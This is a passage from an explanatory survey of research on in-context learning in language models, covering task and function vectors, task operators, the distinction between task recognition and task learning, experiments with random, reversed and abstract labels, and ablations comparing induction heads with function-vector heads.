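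*Off-by-one addition* is a less familiar task: if 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then 3+3 should be 7. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces the extra step to a group of heads that retrieve information from the examples and write a "+1" function at the query. Recognising ordinary addition would give 6, so the examples must have supplied something more. But a model can already add one, so it may have recognised two familiar operations and combined them. A clearer test would use a pairing that training could not have supplied, such as praise with *foo* in the film reviews, and show that the vector changes when the pairing does.

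### A proof about single vectors

Hendel and colleagues warned that one vector might not be enough for complicated tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, turned this into a mathematical result about a simplified transformer with linear attention. In their setting, inputs and outputs are vectors, and the task is to multiply the input by an unknown matrix W. The model estimates W from the n examples in the prompt:

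W′ ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + y_n x_nᵀ

It then predicts W′x for a query x. Dong and colleagues show that a task vector forms at the separator between input and output, and that it is a weighted mixture of the examples. Let x̄ be the mixture of inputs and ȳ the mixture of outputs. In a prompt without examples, the vector acts as a single example:

W′ ∝ ȳ x̄ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so W′x is a multiple of ȳ for any query x. Such a matrix can't generally swap two vectors. Suppose it sends x to y and y back to x. Both then lie on the line through ȳ, so y = c·x for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c², and this has to return x. Hence c is 1 or −1, and y is either x or −x.

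The researchers conjectured that task vectors in real language models also act like a single mixed example. If so, a task vector should fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as changing lower-case letters to capitals and capitals to lower case in the same prompt. They tested this on Llama-7B with ten examples:

| Task | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with one task vector |
|---|---|---|
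| Lower case to capitals | 100% | 91% |
| Capitals to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions mixed | 100% | 55% |
| English to Italian | 84% | 78% |
| Italian to English | 82% | 74% |
| Both directions mixed | 70% | 47% |

On the mixed letter task, the vector usually produced the right letter but chose its case almost at random. Although antonyms work in both directions, the vector scored 73% on them, compared with 83% for examples. This exception fits the theory if opposites behave roughly like x and −x.

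The proof can't apply literally to real models. A capitals vector gives different capitals for different countries, and these don't all lie along one line. Real models also have MLPs and stored facts, which the simplified model lacks. The pattern of failures in real models supports the conjecture, but other explanations could fit it too. For example, a vector extracted after a lower-case dummy letter might carry an instruction to capitalise.

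A failed transplant also does not prove that no suitable vector exists. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trains vectors directly to produce the right answers, and these outperform Hendel's and Todd's vectors across layers, positions and prompt formats. Some failures therefore come from the extraction method.

### Tasks spread over several positions

For some tasks, information about the rule stays spread across the example answers. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found no single position whose vector could carry a categorisation task, but patching the states at all the example answers worked. On a factual task, patching either a single position or all the answers worked, but the answer positions had their greatest effect in earlier layers. This suggests that pieces of information about the rule form at the example answers and later merge into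 one vector at the end of the prompt, though they don't seem to merge in categorisation. The film reviews are also a categorisation task, so a single vector may not describe them well either.

Counting is also difficult to capture in a task vector. Li and colleagues studied 14 simple tasks, two of which involved counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved considerably with more examples, but vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to keep a running total, which it may not compress into one position.

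They also found that a model can represent which task it is doing without holding a usable task vector. A linear classifier trained on the residual stream could identify the task at tokens throughout the prompt, but transplanting the state made a model do the task mainly when the state came from the colon just before an answer. For longer answers that involved several different tasks, the models relied on vectors at several tokens.

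A vector extracted from prompts for a two-step task can carry information about both steps. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) averages the residual stream over prompts for a two-step task, then patches the average into prompts for each step alone. On a scale from 0 (no transfer) to 1 (full recovery), transfer averaged 0.66 across 15 two-step tasks and four models. In some cases, one step transferred well and the other hardly at all.

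### From a fixed vector to a task operator

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) compares the residual stream with and without examples in the prompt and finds that the difference varies with the query. A fixed vector, which changes the model in the same way for every query, can therefore only approximate the effect of the examples.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derived the query-dependent part from the attention formula itself. A head's output is a weighted average of values from earlier positions, so it can be split into a part from the examples and a part from everything else:

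u = w·u′ + b

Here u is the head's output with examples in the prompt, and u′ is what its output would be if it could not attend to them. The number w is the share of attention on the other tokens, and b is the contribution of the examples. The equation is exact for every head and prompt.

Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, whose values average 5, and 30% to the query, whose value is 2. Then w = 0.3, u′ = 2 and b = 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the output is 0.3 × 2 + 3.5 = 4.1. For a query with a value of 6 and the same w and b, the output is 5.3, whereas a fixed vector would supply 4.1 for both queries.

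A task operator is the collection of these w and b values for every head, averaged over a set of prompts. Because the values are fairly stable across queries for the same task, the researchers can apply the averages to a new query without examples. Unlike the two original methods, they intervene at every layer and at every position, including the tokens that the model generates. They compared the methods on four models, using eight examples for each task. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include reversing a list, removing duplicates from a list and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems:

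| Task | No examples | Eight examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.6% | 71.1% | 53.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Reversing | 0.0% | 48.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0% | 37.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% |
| GSM8K | 37.9% | 80.1% | 41.3% | 41.7% | 75.8% |

The function vector does not always fail to remove duplicates. In Qwen3-8B, it averaged 55.8% over ten random choices of examples, while the task operator averaged 63.9%.

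Much of the operator's advantage comes from where it intervenes. In Qwen3-4B, when Xiong and colleagues restricted it to the fixed words of the prompt template, accuracy on reversing lists fell from 39.1% to 7.8%, while translation stayed at 67.2%. Reversing depends heavily on changes at the list's tokens, which a vector at the final colon can't reproduce.

The researchers also tried the operator with only w or only b, again on the template words, refitting the remaining values. Each version scored zero on translation, capital letters, reversing and removing duplicates, which shows that their operator needs both parts. Their conclusion that a purely additive change is insufficient does not hold for additive vectors in general, because a function vector is purely additive and scored 94.5% on capital letters in the same model.

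### Instructions and examples

The capitals task can also be given as the instruction *Map a country to its capital city*. If a model represents a task the same way however the task is given, instructions and examples should produce the same vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 50 of Todd's tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

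Instructions have no outputs to shuffle, so the researchers made uninformative prompts by replacing each instruction with unrelated text of similar probability, taken from random sequences, natural text or instructions for other tasks. They then scored the heads as before. In the best models, the resulting function vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%.

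Most of the heads were different, however. The two kinds of prompt shared seven of their 20 highest-scoring heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Even four is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would share fewer than one on average. The two mechanisms therefore overlap only partly.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, as it would if they carried different information. But in some cases adding the same vector twice worked equally well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector. The heads also weren't interchangeable, since vectors built from the instruction heads' outputs on examples generally worked better than vectors built from the example heads' outputs on instructions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that following examples is the more basic ability,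 because models can do it before the additional training that makes them follow instructions well. They also point out that their method can't rule out a common representation elsewhere in the model.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four models seven tasks, such as antonyms and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same task, function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. Todd's 20 templates varied only prefixes and separators, which probably explains why function vectors had seemed more independent of format earlier.

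The researchers then looked instead for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the task was the same, whatever the format. They call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads for concept vectors and the top 20 for function vectors had at most four in common.

The two kinds of vector also affected the models differently. In one prompt for Llama-3.1-70B that mixed antonyms with translation into French, the query was *salty*. An antonym function vector from English examples raised the probability of *sweet* by 56 percentage points. The one from French examples favoured French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. The concept vectors favoured *sweet* for all three kinds of examples, by 35 to 54 points.

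Concept vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and almost no effect in prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from one format into another, which should have favoured heads that represent the task independently of format. This test again identified the FV heads, not the concept-vector heads. The models contain a representation of the task that is largely independent of format, but it mostly does not drive their answers.

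## Task recognition and task learning

Transplanting a task vector can't show whether the model learned the task during training or from the examples in the prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates these possibilities into task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the prompt to identify a task it learned during training, then applies what it learned. In task learning, the model learns the input-output mapping from the pairs in the prompt.

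They express recognition as an equation. If a model only recognises tasks, its prediction depends on which inputs and outputs the prompt contains, but not on how the prompt pairs them:

p(y | x_q, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x_q, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Film reviews next to the words *positive* and *negative* are enough to suggest sentiment classification. A model that only recognised the task would therefore give the same answer if every example had the wrong label. Pan and colleagues define task learning as the ability to learn a mapping that was not in the training data, which requires correct input-label pairs. They give an equation for task recognition but not for task learning.

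Some cases fit neither definition. In the prompt *hot: cold, cold: hot, wet: dry, dry: wet, tall:*, the same four words serve as inputs and outputs, as they would if the task were to repeat each word. Only the pairing shows that the task is to name opposites. A model that answers *short* has used the pairing, which the equation rules out, but it had learned about opposites before seeing the prompt. A model can therefore be sensitive to the pairing without having learned a new task.

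### Recognition as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already given a mathematical account of recognition. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept that shapes its text. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it does the same with a few-shot prompt:

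p(y | S, x_q) = Σ_c p(y | x_q, c) · p(c | S, x_q)

Here S is the set of examples and c runs over the tasks the model knows. The prediction is an average over these tasks, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, a task's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to each example.

Suppose a model knows only two tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The prompt is *Greece: Athens, Egypt: Cairo, China: Beijing, Turkey:*. Under each task, the correct answer has a probability of 0.9. Athens and Cairo are both capitals and largest cities, so they fit the two tasks equally well. Beijing is China's capital, but Shanghai is its largest city, so Beijing has a probability of only 0.1 under the largest-city task. Ankara also has a probability of 0.1 under that task,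 because Istanbul is larger.

| Examples so far | Weight of "capital" | Weight of "largest city" | Probability of *Ankara* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Greece | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Greece, Egypt | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Greece, Egypt, China | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

The first two examples multiply both weights by the same number, so the relative weights stay the same. The third gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for "capital" and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for "largest city", which raises the weight of "capital" to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. The probability of *Ankara* is then 0.93 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.1, or about 0.84. A fourth example, *Australia: Canberra*, would raise the weight of "capital" to about 0.99.

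This calculation only shifts weight among tasks the model already knows. Xie and colleagues assume that the right task is among them and prove that predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, if that task is distinct enough from the others. Each example has to provide more information about the task than is lost to the prompt's unusual form, since ordinary documents don't string together unrelated examples. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial text generated from hidden concepts. The networks became capable of ICL, and tests with the concept structure removed showed that this ability depended on it.

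Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, extend the theory to finite numbers of examples. They conclude that, when training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, ICL is more about identifying a task than learning it. In both proofs, much of this conclusion comes from the assumptions, because if the mixture already contains the right task, a model only has to identify it.

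Real language models follow the Bayesian scheme approximately at best. When the order of examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian model's predictions should have the martingale property, meaning that adding examples sampled from its own predictions should not change those predictions on average. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate this property, and an argument based on that evidence that their ICL is not Bayesian. A model could still recognise tasks without updating its probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

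### Random labels

The Bayesian account explains why wrong pairings might do little harm. The prompt *Greece: Cairo, Egypt: Beijing* fits the capitals task badly, but it fits arithmetic or sentiment classification even worse. The countries and cities are evidence for the capitals task even when they are paired wrongly.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how wrong labels in the examples affect performance on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They compared prompts with no examples, 16 correctly labelled examples, and 16 randomly labelled examples. They used six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, and two methods of scoring each model's answers. In nearly all of these 12 combinations, random labels gave scores only 0–5 percentage points lower than correct labels did. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification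 and 1.7 on multiple choice. In follow-up tests with two of the models, examples with only wrong labels still worked better than no examples.

Other changes to the prompt lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3–16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5–16 points when models predicted the label directly. When the researchers removed the labels or the inputs, so that the prompt no longer consisted of pairs, the examples helped little or not at all. Min and colleagues concluded that language models don't learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, but that they do if learning also includes adapting to the format and to the kinds of inputs and labels.

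In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) rejected the claim that models ignore how inputs are paired with labels. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of examples that fitted in the context. They measured both accuracy and the log probability of the correct label. When a model beat chance with correctly labelled examples, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. For LLaMA-2-70B, the average difference in log probability was 0.51 on film-review sentences, which means correct examples made the right label about 1.7 times as probable. The difference was 0.80 on news topics but only 0.04 on one dataset of paraphrases.

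Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why the earlier study found so little effect. It measured only whether answers were right or wrong, used 16 examples although the effect grows with more, included just one model with over 20 billion weights, and may have used some tasks on which models were close to guessing anyway. Min and colleagues had also noted that their averages hid larger effects, including a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial text.

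Random labels can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. With two classes, about half of them contradict the real mapping. A model that learns from these pairs picks up noise, so accuracy with random labels is a clean measure of recognition only in a model that can't learn from them. Kossen and colleagues found that this accuracy sometimes fell close to guessing in LLaMA models. Those models had probably recognised the task, but the false pairs then overrode their prior knowledge.

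A transformer with no knowledge of language has no other information to use when labels are random. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a small transformer reached 78.3% accuracy on an artificial classification task. Shuffling the labels reduced its accuracy to 49.6%, which is chance level.

### New labels and reversed labels

To isolate task learning, Pan and colleagues added a condition with abstract labels, such as numbers, letters or symbols. They found that models associated even *0* with *negative*, so they randomly reassigned the labels to classes for each prompt. A model can't know this assignment from training, so it has to use the input-label pairs in the prompt to score above chance. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets, comparing abstract labels with random labels and correct ("gold") ones.

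With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts included more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, while the largest models did better once they had 32 examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples with abstract labels to match their accuracy with gold labels. Accuracy with abstract labels rose less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

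Pan and colleagues concluded that recognition is already present in small models, while learning emerges as models get larger. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Performance with random labels could also stay flat across model sizes if larger models recognise tasks better but false pairs mislead them more. The abstract and random conditions are also hard to compare directly, because the abstract prompts dropped the natural-language wording of the task as well as its usual labels.

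Wei and colleagues, who introduced the *foo* and *bar* labels, also tested reversed labels, calling favorable reviews *negative* and unfavorable ones *positive*. They used 16 examples per class and graded answers by the original labels, so a model that followed the reversal would score below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% with the original labels to 22.5% with fully reversed ones. Smaller models mostly kept answering with the original labels.

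Wei and colleagues describe overriding prior knowledge as an ability that emerges with size, but the comparison is not straightforward. The size of text-davinci-002 is not public, and the accuracy of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 fell only to about guessing level. They classed GPT-3 as "small" because it behaved like the smaller models, which makes the link with size partly circular. PaLM, a family of Google models that differ only in size, provides better evidence, with accuracy falling as low as 31%.

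Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with further training on tasks phrased as instructions, never scored clearly below guessing with reversed labels. But when the labels were *foo* and *bar*, the Flan-PaLM with eight billion weights beat the ordinary version by 9.6 points. It was better at learning a new mapping but less likely to let one override a label's familiar meaning. The reversed-label test therefore measures whether a model follows the example pairs or the labels' familiar meanings when the two conflict, and a model that fails it may still be able to learn from the pairs.

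Kossen and colleagues found that adding more examples with reversed labels changed predictions only up to a point. Additional instructions helped but did not fully solve the problem. These findings fit Wei's results better than the two papers' titles suggest. A complete reversal would have lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 90.3% to 9.7%, so even that model followed the examples only partly.

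A model can follow reversed labels by classifying the review as usual and then swapping the answer. As with off-by-one addition, this adds one step to a familiar task.

### Recognition and learning in the film reviews

*Foo* and *bar* have no usual meaning to override, but a model can still link them to a distinction it already knows. Without the pairing of inputs with labels, it could only guess between the two, so a score above 50% counts as task learning by Pan's definition.

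The model still depends on training to recognize praise, since "The whole cast is superb" and "I would happily see it again" share no important words. If the model were already set to sort reviews by sentiment, one example would be enough to show which label meant praise.

The examples also have to show that sentiment is the relevant distinction, because the same two labels could separate long reviews from short ones, or comments on the acting from comments on the plot. Training makes sentiment a likely choice, and the examples confirm it. The model recognises this distinction and learns which label goes with each sentiment, so the task involves both recognition and learning.

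One could instead call the whole process recognition by treating each combination of a known distinction and a pair of labels as a separate known task. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that the way models adapt to *foo* and *bar*, and to reversed labels, is consistent with Bayesian updating. But Bayesian updating can describe either recognition or learning, depending on which hypotheses the model starts with. If those include every possible assignment of labels, "recognition" covers almost anything a model could learn from a prompt, and the contrast with learning disappears. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that models may map abstract labels back to concepts from training. Task learning would then be partly an advanced form of recognition.

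Kossen and colleagues designed a task that depends less on recognising something learned in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who had written each one. The messages could not have been in the training data, so the models could not have learned beforehand how these two people wrote. LLaMA-2 models still scored significantly above guessing, and larger ones did better. The models probably relied on familiar features of style, but they could learn which features belonged to which author only from the examples in the prompt.

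### Disguising the inputs

Abstract labels leave the inputs readable, so a model can still identify sentiment as the likely task. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the inputs and keeps the labels. Its reversible cipher always replaces a chosen token with the same token, so *love* might become *today* throughout the prompt. Its irreversible cipher uses a new random replacement for each occurrence. Both ciphers change the same tokens, but only the reversible one has a consistent code to learn, so the paper uses the difference in accuracy between the two as a measure of learning.

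They also picked examples that contained the replaced tokens from the query, where possible, so that the model had a chance to learn the relevant substitutions. On Amazon product reviews with 60% of the vocabulary replaced, Llama-3.1-8B scored as follows:

| Examples | Irreversible cipher | Reversible cipher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 67.8% | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 64.7% | 72.3% | 7.6 points |
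| 50 | 72.5% | 82.6% | 10.1 points |

Across four models and four datasets, the difference with 20 examples ranged from −0.5 to 9.5 points and was usually positive. It was no larger in the 70-billion-weight Llama than in the 8-billion-weight one. In the abstract-label experiments, by contrast, learning improved with size, which suggests that the two tests measure somewhat different things.

A positive difference doesn't prove that a model has worked out the cipher. If *today* replaces *love* in several favorable reviews, the model can associate *today* with the favorable label. This is still learning from the examples, but it doesn't require the model to recover the original sentence. The model may also recognize the task from the words left unchanged. Even with the irreversible cipher, Llama-3.1-8B scored well above the 50% expected from guessing.

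### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Min's finding has held up best for small models, familiar tasks and modest numbers of examples. It has not held up as a general claim that models ignore how inputs and labels are paired, and recent work focuses more on how far learning from examples extends. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that ICL meets the mathematical definition of learning, but finds it limited in practice. His experiments controlled for memorisation, prompt wording, and differences between the examples and the test cases. As the number of examples grew, the choice of model and prompt style mattered less. The models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to changes in the distribution of test cases.

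According to a summary by DAIR.AI Academy, when de Wynter replaced the words of the instructions with a meaningless jumble, models given enough examples did as well as with normal instructions. Accuracy was about 94% on a pattern-matching task, but reversing strings and solving mazes remained difficult. Closely related tasks differed by up to 31% in peak accuracy, and simple machine-learning methods beat the average ICL result on about half the tasks.

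These findings show limits to what models can learn from examples, but they don't mean that models only recognise tasks, since ordinary statistical methods also tend to fail on data unlike their training examples. The success with jumbled instructions points towards learning, because the examples had to make up for the missing description. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) also takes a middle position, concluding that ICL goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

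Results with reversed labels are also less stable than a simple threshold in model size would predict. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used eight sentiment and topic datasets to test OLMo3 and Apertus models at many points in their training. On one set of film reviews, small models consistently kept to the usual labels, while large models often followed the reversed ones. But as training continued, the same model could suddenly switch back and forth between following the examples and ignoring them. A snapshot that followed reversed labels on one dataset often did not on another, although larger models were more consistent.

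Accuracy with correct labels stayed stable throughout, so ordinary few-shot accuracy did not reflect large changes in whether a model would follow examples that contradicted what it had learned in training.

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in a language model's training text, so it is hard to say which tasks are new to the model. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, avoided this problem by training transformers on linear functions they had chosen themselves. With little diversity among the training functions, the transformers could do ICL only on similar functions. With more diversity, they generalised to the whole space of linear functions. The first result resembles task recognition and the second resembles task learning, so the variety of training tasks can determine which one a transformer acquires.

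Favouring either task recognition or task learning may weaken the other. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, a theoretical analysis, Azizian and Hasan (2025) find that heavy-tailed training distributions, in which extreme cases are relatively common, help a model select the right task when the prompt differs from its training data. These distributions also worsen generalisation, especially when data are scarce.

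### Similar examples as a separate variable

In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) propose describing ICL with two independent variables: whether the model recognises the task, and whether the prompt contains an example similar to the query. They treat access to similar examples as a matter of degree and do not sharply divide known mappings from new ones.

To measure recognition, they look inside the model at the label tokens. They convert the residual stream after each layer into a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary, then find the position of a word that names the task, such as *capital*:

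peak inverse rank = max over layers of (1 / rank of the task word)

The score is 1 if *capital* ranks first in any layer and close to 0 if it never ranks near the top. For a prompt that pairs France with Paris, then Germany with Berlin, the score at *Berlin* reached 1 in the 17th layer.

The researchers sorted datasets by this score and tested eight models with up to 40 billion weights. To guarantee a similar example, they put the query itself among the examples, with either the correct label or a wrong one. They found four patterns:

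| | Similar example in the prompt | No similar example |
|---|---|---|
| Task recognised | The model uses both its prior knowledge and the similar example's label | The model relies on prior knowledge, and more examples add little |
| Task not recognised | The model copies the similar example's label | The model tends to repeat the first example's label |

This explains why studies have disagreed about how much correct labels matter. They matter a great deal when the model has to copy from a similar example, but little when it can already do the task and no example resembles the query, as in many of Min's tests.

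When the similar example had a wrong label and the model recognised the task, small models tended to copy the error, while larger ones tended to rely on prior knowledge. By contrast, Wei and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to follow wrong labels. The results are compatible because they reversed every label in the prompt, which created a consistent rule. A single wrong label among correct ones looks more like a mistake, so a good learner should treat the two cases differently.

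The evidence that the two variables are independent is weaker. An example identical to the query tests copying, whereas most useful examples are only partly similar to the query. The datasets for tasks the models recognised also differed in other ways from the datasets for tasks they didn't. The models recognised sentiment classification and two small tasks with 50 simple pairs each, but not question or emotion classification.

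The peak inverse rank may also miss recognition. When Zhao and colleagues replaced *Paris* with *bar* and *Berlin* with *foo*, the score fell to 0. That prompt has no rule for determining the label for Italy, whereas in the film reviews *foo* consistently marks praise. A model might also represent the difference between praise and complaint at a *foo* token without ranking the word *sentiment* highly.

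If the score were low for the film reviews too, the proposal would have to attribute a correct answer to similar examples. The last review resembles the earlier favorable ones mainly in expressing praise. A model has to know the difference between praise and complaint to find that resemblance, so in this case finding similar examples depends on the same knowledge as recognising the task.

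## Which attention heads carry which part

Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by changing the prompt and comparing the answers, without looking for the parts of the model responsible. Work on induction heads and function vector (FV) heads started by identifying such parts. Several groups have since tried to link attention heads to performance by scoring every head in a model, removing the highest-scoring ones and measuring what the model could no longer do.

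### Induction heads and FV heads in 12 models

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector (FV) heads in 12 open models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They gave every head two scores. The induction score measured prefix matching on repeated random tokens, and the FV score measured how well the head's average output restored correct answers when the examples in the prompt were shuffled. They counted the top 2% of heads on each score as the model's induction heads and FV heads.

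In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, 5–15% of the induction heads were also FV heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has only about 20, so a 15% overlap would be three heads. Two random groups of that size would share 0.4 heads on average. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so each of its groups contains a single head, and zero overlap is weak evidence that the groups are separate.

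Although the two groups of heads are mostly separate, induction and FV scores are correlated. In most models, FV heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on FV score. The layout of a few-shot prompt may explain part of this. At the last colon of *Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:*, an induction head finds the earlier colons and attends to the tokens after them, *Athens* and *Beijing*. FV heads also attend mostly to these example outputs, so a head that copies by matching separators could also carry information about the task. The two kinds of head are also close together, with induction heads in the early to middle layers and FV heads slightly deeper.

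### Ablation with exclusion

Because of this correlation, a drop in few-shot accuracy after removing induction heads may come from losing heads that also rank high on FV score. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran their ablations in two ways. They used mean ablation, removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads at a time, and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. They computed the FV scores on 26 other tasks, so a head couldn't be selected merely because it suited the test tasks.

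The researchers first removed the top heads from each ranking. Removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones. As the researchers removed more heads, the two lists had more heads in common, and the effects of the two ablations became more similar. These results alone would suggest that both kinds of head support few-shot accuracy, but the overlap makes it harder to separate their contributions.

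They then repeated the test with exclusion. When removing FV heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by induction score, and when removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score. Suppose a model has 100 heads, so that each group contains two:

| | Ranking, highest first | Heads to skip | First three heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV score | 7, 3, 9, 1 | 3 and 5 (top two for induction) | 7, 9, 1 |
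| Induction score | 3, 5, 7, 2, 8 | 7 and 3 (top two for FV) | 5, 2, 8 |

With exclusion, removing FV heads still lowered few-shot accuracy considerably. Removing induction heads now had little effect, and in models with over a billion weights it lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. The gap between the two ablations grew with model size, from almost nothing in Pythia-70M. The results were similar when the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero or replaced them with the output of another random head.

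This result reversed the earlier interpretation of such ablations. Crosbie and Shutova had removed induction heads from larger models and seen few-shot performance drop, but they had not controlled for the correlation between induction and FV scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such drops came from heads that act as both induction and FV heads. Crosbie and Shutova also found a drop when they blocked only the heads' induction attention pattern, but this doesn't rule out the new explanation, because an FV head may use the same pattern at the prompt's last colon to read the example outputs.

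Exclusion leaves heads that do two jobs out of both comparisons, so it can't show whether those heads help by copying or by carrying the task. It also removes only the clearest cases of overlap. In the example above, head 7 stays in the FV ablation even though it ranks third for induction.

The comparison is also uneven because the FV score measures how much a head changes the answers to few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers are likely to matter for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The more informative result is that the model lost little without the other induction heads.

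The token-loss difference gives a fairer comparison because neither score uses it. Yin and Steinhardt computed it on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training text. In their smallest models, neither ablation with exclusion had a significant effect compared with removing random heads. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did. This gap narrowed as models grew, while the gap in few-shot accuracy widened. The largest models therefore give the strongest evidence that few-shot accuracy depends on FV heads, but weaker evidence that the token-loss difference depends particularly on induction heads.

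The head scores don't explain these trends. Induction scores were similar across model sizes, and FV scores showed no clear trend. Llama 2 had very low FV scores, yet its few-shot accuracy also depended more on FV heads than on induction heads. The FV score tests one head at a time, so Llama 2's scores may be low because its heads contribute more evenly. In most models, function vectors restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffled examples, but they didn't in Pythia-2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest this may be because its heads are small, with internal vectors of 80 numbers compared with 128 in some models of similar size.

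### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points during training, which lasted 143,000 steps (updates of the weights). Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and FV heads at about step 16,000, though these dates are rough because there were only eight measurements. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while FV scores rose gradually until the end of training.

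Many FV heads started as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were as high as those of specialised induction heads, then declined as their FV scores rose. The researchers found no change in the other direction, and the heads that finished as induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. The model learns the simpler mechanism first and gradually replaces it with a more effective one. This would explain why few-shot accuracy begins to rise when induction heads appear and keeps rising as FV heads develop, and why a finished model can do without most of its remaining induction heads. But some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not every FV head began as an induction head. The researchers propose removing induction heads during training to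 see how this affects the way FV heads develop.

Yin and Steinhardt's second conjecture is that an FV head combines induction with another mechanism. Such a head continues to perform induction, but its induction score falls because its attention serves several purposes. If so, the heads that do both should be the important ones. But removing FV heads without high induction scores also lowered few-shot accuracy substantially, which they regard as a serious problem for the conjecture.

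The induction score only measures whether a head matches identical tokens. A head that matched items by their role in a pattern could get a low score while doing something very similar to induction. This weakens the objection, which assumes that a head with a low score isn't doing induction.

### Induction over roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found heads that seem to work this way in Llama-3-70B. Their prompts contain two complete examples of a rule and an unfinished third, all made from random English tokens:

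```
lamp seven lamp
crust violin crust
moss tin
```

The rule here is ABA, so the answer is *moss*. Under the other rule, ABB, it would be *tin*. An ordinary induction head can't solve the problem because *tin* has not occurred before, but the model still answered 95% of such prompts correctly.

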